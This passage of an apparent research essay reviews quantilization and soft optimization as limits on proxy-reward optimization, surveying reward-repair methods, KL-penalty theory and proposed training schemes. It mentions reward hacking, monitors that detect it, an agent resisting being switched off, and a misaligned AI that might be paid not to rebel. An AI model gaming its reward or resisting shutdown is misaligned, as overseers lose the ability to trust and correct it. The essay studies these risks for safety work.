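Taylor proposed *targeted-impact* quantilization as a way to get more benefit without a proportional rise in risk. As MIRI summarizes it, designers specify a restricted domain in which the agent must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall.

Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement comes from. The condition at the end of Taylor's argument looked identical to the one for an ordinary quantilizer, so the two methods seemed to be the same algorithm. Jermyn asked readers for an explanation, but none of the replies gave one.

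Soft optimization can in principle perform better if hidden cost depends only on certain side effects. Suppose a factory has 1,000 equally likely production schedules, 990 with normal emissions and 10 with double. An ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1 must spread its choices over 100 schedules. If emissions are the only possible source of hidden cost, designers can instead cap the probability of each emissions level. The agent may then choose the most productive schedule with normal emissions every time, because this raises the chance of normal emissions only from 99% to 100%.

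That schedule becomes 1,000 times as likely as before. If it also wears out the machinery, the cap on emissions doesn't limit that damage. The designers have to know which side effects matter and predict them accurately, but a quantilizer is most useful when they can't.

### When the reference policy is weak

A trusted policy can be safe and still perform too poorly to be a useful starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested weak reference policies in four of the tasks used earlier to compare distances over actions and states: glucose control, traffic, pandemic policy and tomato watering. The tomato-watering policy, for instance, had learned to water only some of the plants. None of the distance penalties it tested worked well with these policies.

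They used the reference for comparison instead. Their method adds a learned correction to the proxy reward and repeats these steps:

1. Train an agent on the corrected proxy.
2. Collect preferences between its behaviour and the reference policy's.
3. Where the original proxy ranked a pair wrongly, lower the reward of the worse behaviour.
4. Where it ranked a pair correctly, keep the correction close to zero.

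The resulting agents beat the reference policy in all four tasks, and by the end they matched or beat every alternative method. The method worked even when the reference was a randomly initialized network. However, the preferences came from a simulation that used the true reward. In glucose control, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse. The correction can remove only errors that show up in the comparisons, so it doesn't replace a limit on rare harm.

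*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the same trade-off in theory. It proves that, under certain conditions, a proxy must contain an enormous amount of information about the true goal to be safe for a very capable maximizer. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others, which makes specifying a safe proxy harder than it is in practice.

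Marklund and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, any amount of information, however small, is enough for some proxy and some penalty weight to improve on the starting policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It doesn't guarantee a large improvement or provide a way to find the right weight. They also acknowledge that constraining an agent limits the value it can produce, and call reducing the risk without losing capability an important open problem.

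### A small literature beside a large one

Researchers worked out much of the theory of quantilizers within three years. By 2018, Kosoy had extended it to sequences of decisions in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*. Direct experiments have been few and small, mainly Carey's three control tasks and the grid world of Everitt and colleagues. GreaterWrong's page on quantilization lists only 19 posts between September 2015 and June 2025, and several are about related ideas.

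Far more people now study KL regularization and reward hacking, and much of their work tries to detect or repair a bad proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites methods that audit reward models, monitor a model's internal activations for signs of hacking, and train models to report hacking in their written reasoning. The targeted labelling that Dandapanthula and colleagues tested also repairs the proxy.

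Some researchers still work on limiting the optimizer. Ebtekar and Cohen continue a series of papers on cautious agents that Cohen and Marcus Hutter began by 2020. Cross and colleagues at Dovetail Research prove that in a continuous world, a proxy can agree closely with human values almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible outcome under unlimited optimization. They construct such a proxy by adding a thin spike at the worst state, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. They name quantilizers as a possible way forward but don't analyze how a quantilizer would perform.

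### Dead end, or a limit without a training method

Some critics consider quantilization a dead end because an agent doesn't have to take a goal to its extreme to come into conflict with people. An agent that aims to make only a few trillion paperclips may still try to stop anyone from switching it off. Designers of alternatives add that harmful plans may not be rare among those that reach a goal, so an agent should check plans against explicit safety criteria instead of relying on random selection to avoid harmful ones.

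As with power-seeking, these objections are strong when the base distribution is uniform over possible plans and weaker when it is human behaviour. A quantilizing agent can also use explicit safety criteria to reject unsafe plans before it ranks the rest.

Quantilization got a milder verdict in 2026. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have the wrong goals, people might be able to pay it not to rebel. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed to Taylor's paper, a co-author of the report called quantilization "a cool idea" but thought how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

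Sampling works when q is not too small. A very small q takes a huge number of draws, and how to train a model to reproduce the selection without them is an open problem. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) partly solves this. It replaces each response's reward with its rank, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher, and then applies a KL penalty. Only the top 23% of responses become more likely at β = 0.1, the top 5% at β = 0.01, and the top 1% at β = 0.001.

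Using ranks instead of raw scores also avoids a problem that KL penalties have with extreme scores. A rank can't exceed 1, so under the formula for exponential reweighting, no response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = β has the same cap, so the same limit on hidden cost applies. But the limit holds only if training reaches the exact optimum, and trained policies often fall well short of it.

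Benjamin Kolb, then a master's student, proposed a more direct method in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project plan for the 2025 AI Safety Camp. The agent would learn from a capped version of its total reward r:

capped reward = ln σ(r − t), where t is the threshold and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

An episode five points below the threshold scores about −5, one exactly at it scores −0.7, and one five points above scores almost zero. Reward beyond the threshold therefore adds very little to the score. Making the curve steeper during training brings the agent closer to an exact quantilizer over whole episodes.

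The method is less exact when outcomes depend partly on chance, because the agent can't control chance. Kolb planned to test it in environments with deliberate reward hacks and on small language models, with ordinary KL-style training as the baseline. The plan includes no results.

### Competition and tasks nobody has demonstrated

Competing developers have a commercial reason to limit optimization when its failures are visible. Customers notice padded or garbled text, so developers benefit from stopping training before the output gets worse. But a one-in-a-million disaster rarely appears in a product test, and a developer who guards against it may look slower than a rival who doesn't. Several teams have already dropped the KL penalty from reasoning training. Developers would find a thousand draws per decision much harder to accept, and anyone who can set q can loosen the protection without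 retraining the model. They are more likely to adopt light selection, at around ten draws, especially if customers or regulators ask for evidence about rare failures.

Finding a suitable base distribution may become harder than drawing enough samples from it. Marklund and colleagues observe that the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. If one expert plan in a trillion would work, finding it takes 40 bits of selection and about a trillion draws, and the limit on hidden harm rises a trillionfold.

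A related problem arises when people could do each part of a task but nobody has done the whole task. No one has supervised ten thousand programs at once, so a model of how a person would do it is mostly extrapolation. Designers can divide the job into steps that people have demonstrated, but harm can build up across the steps.

Developers could also use an earlier AI system as the base, after reviewing its work. If reviewers find no serious harm in 100,000 independent tasks, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.003%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then keep its rate of serious harm below 0.3% on the same kind of task. This depends on reviewers recognizing harm in work they may not be able to do themselves.
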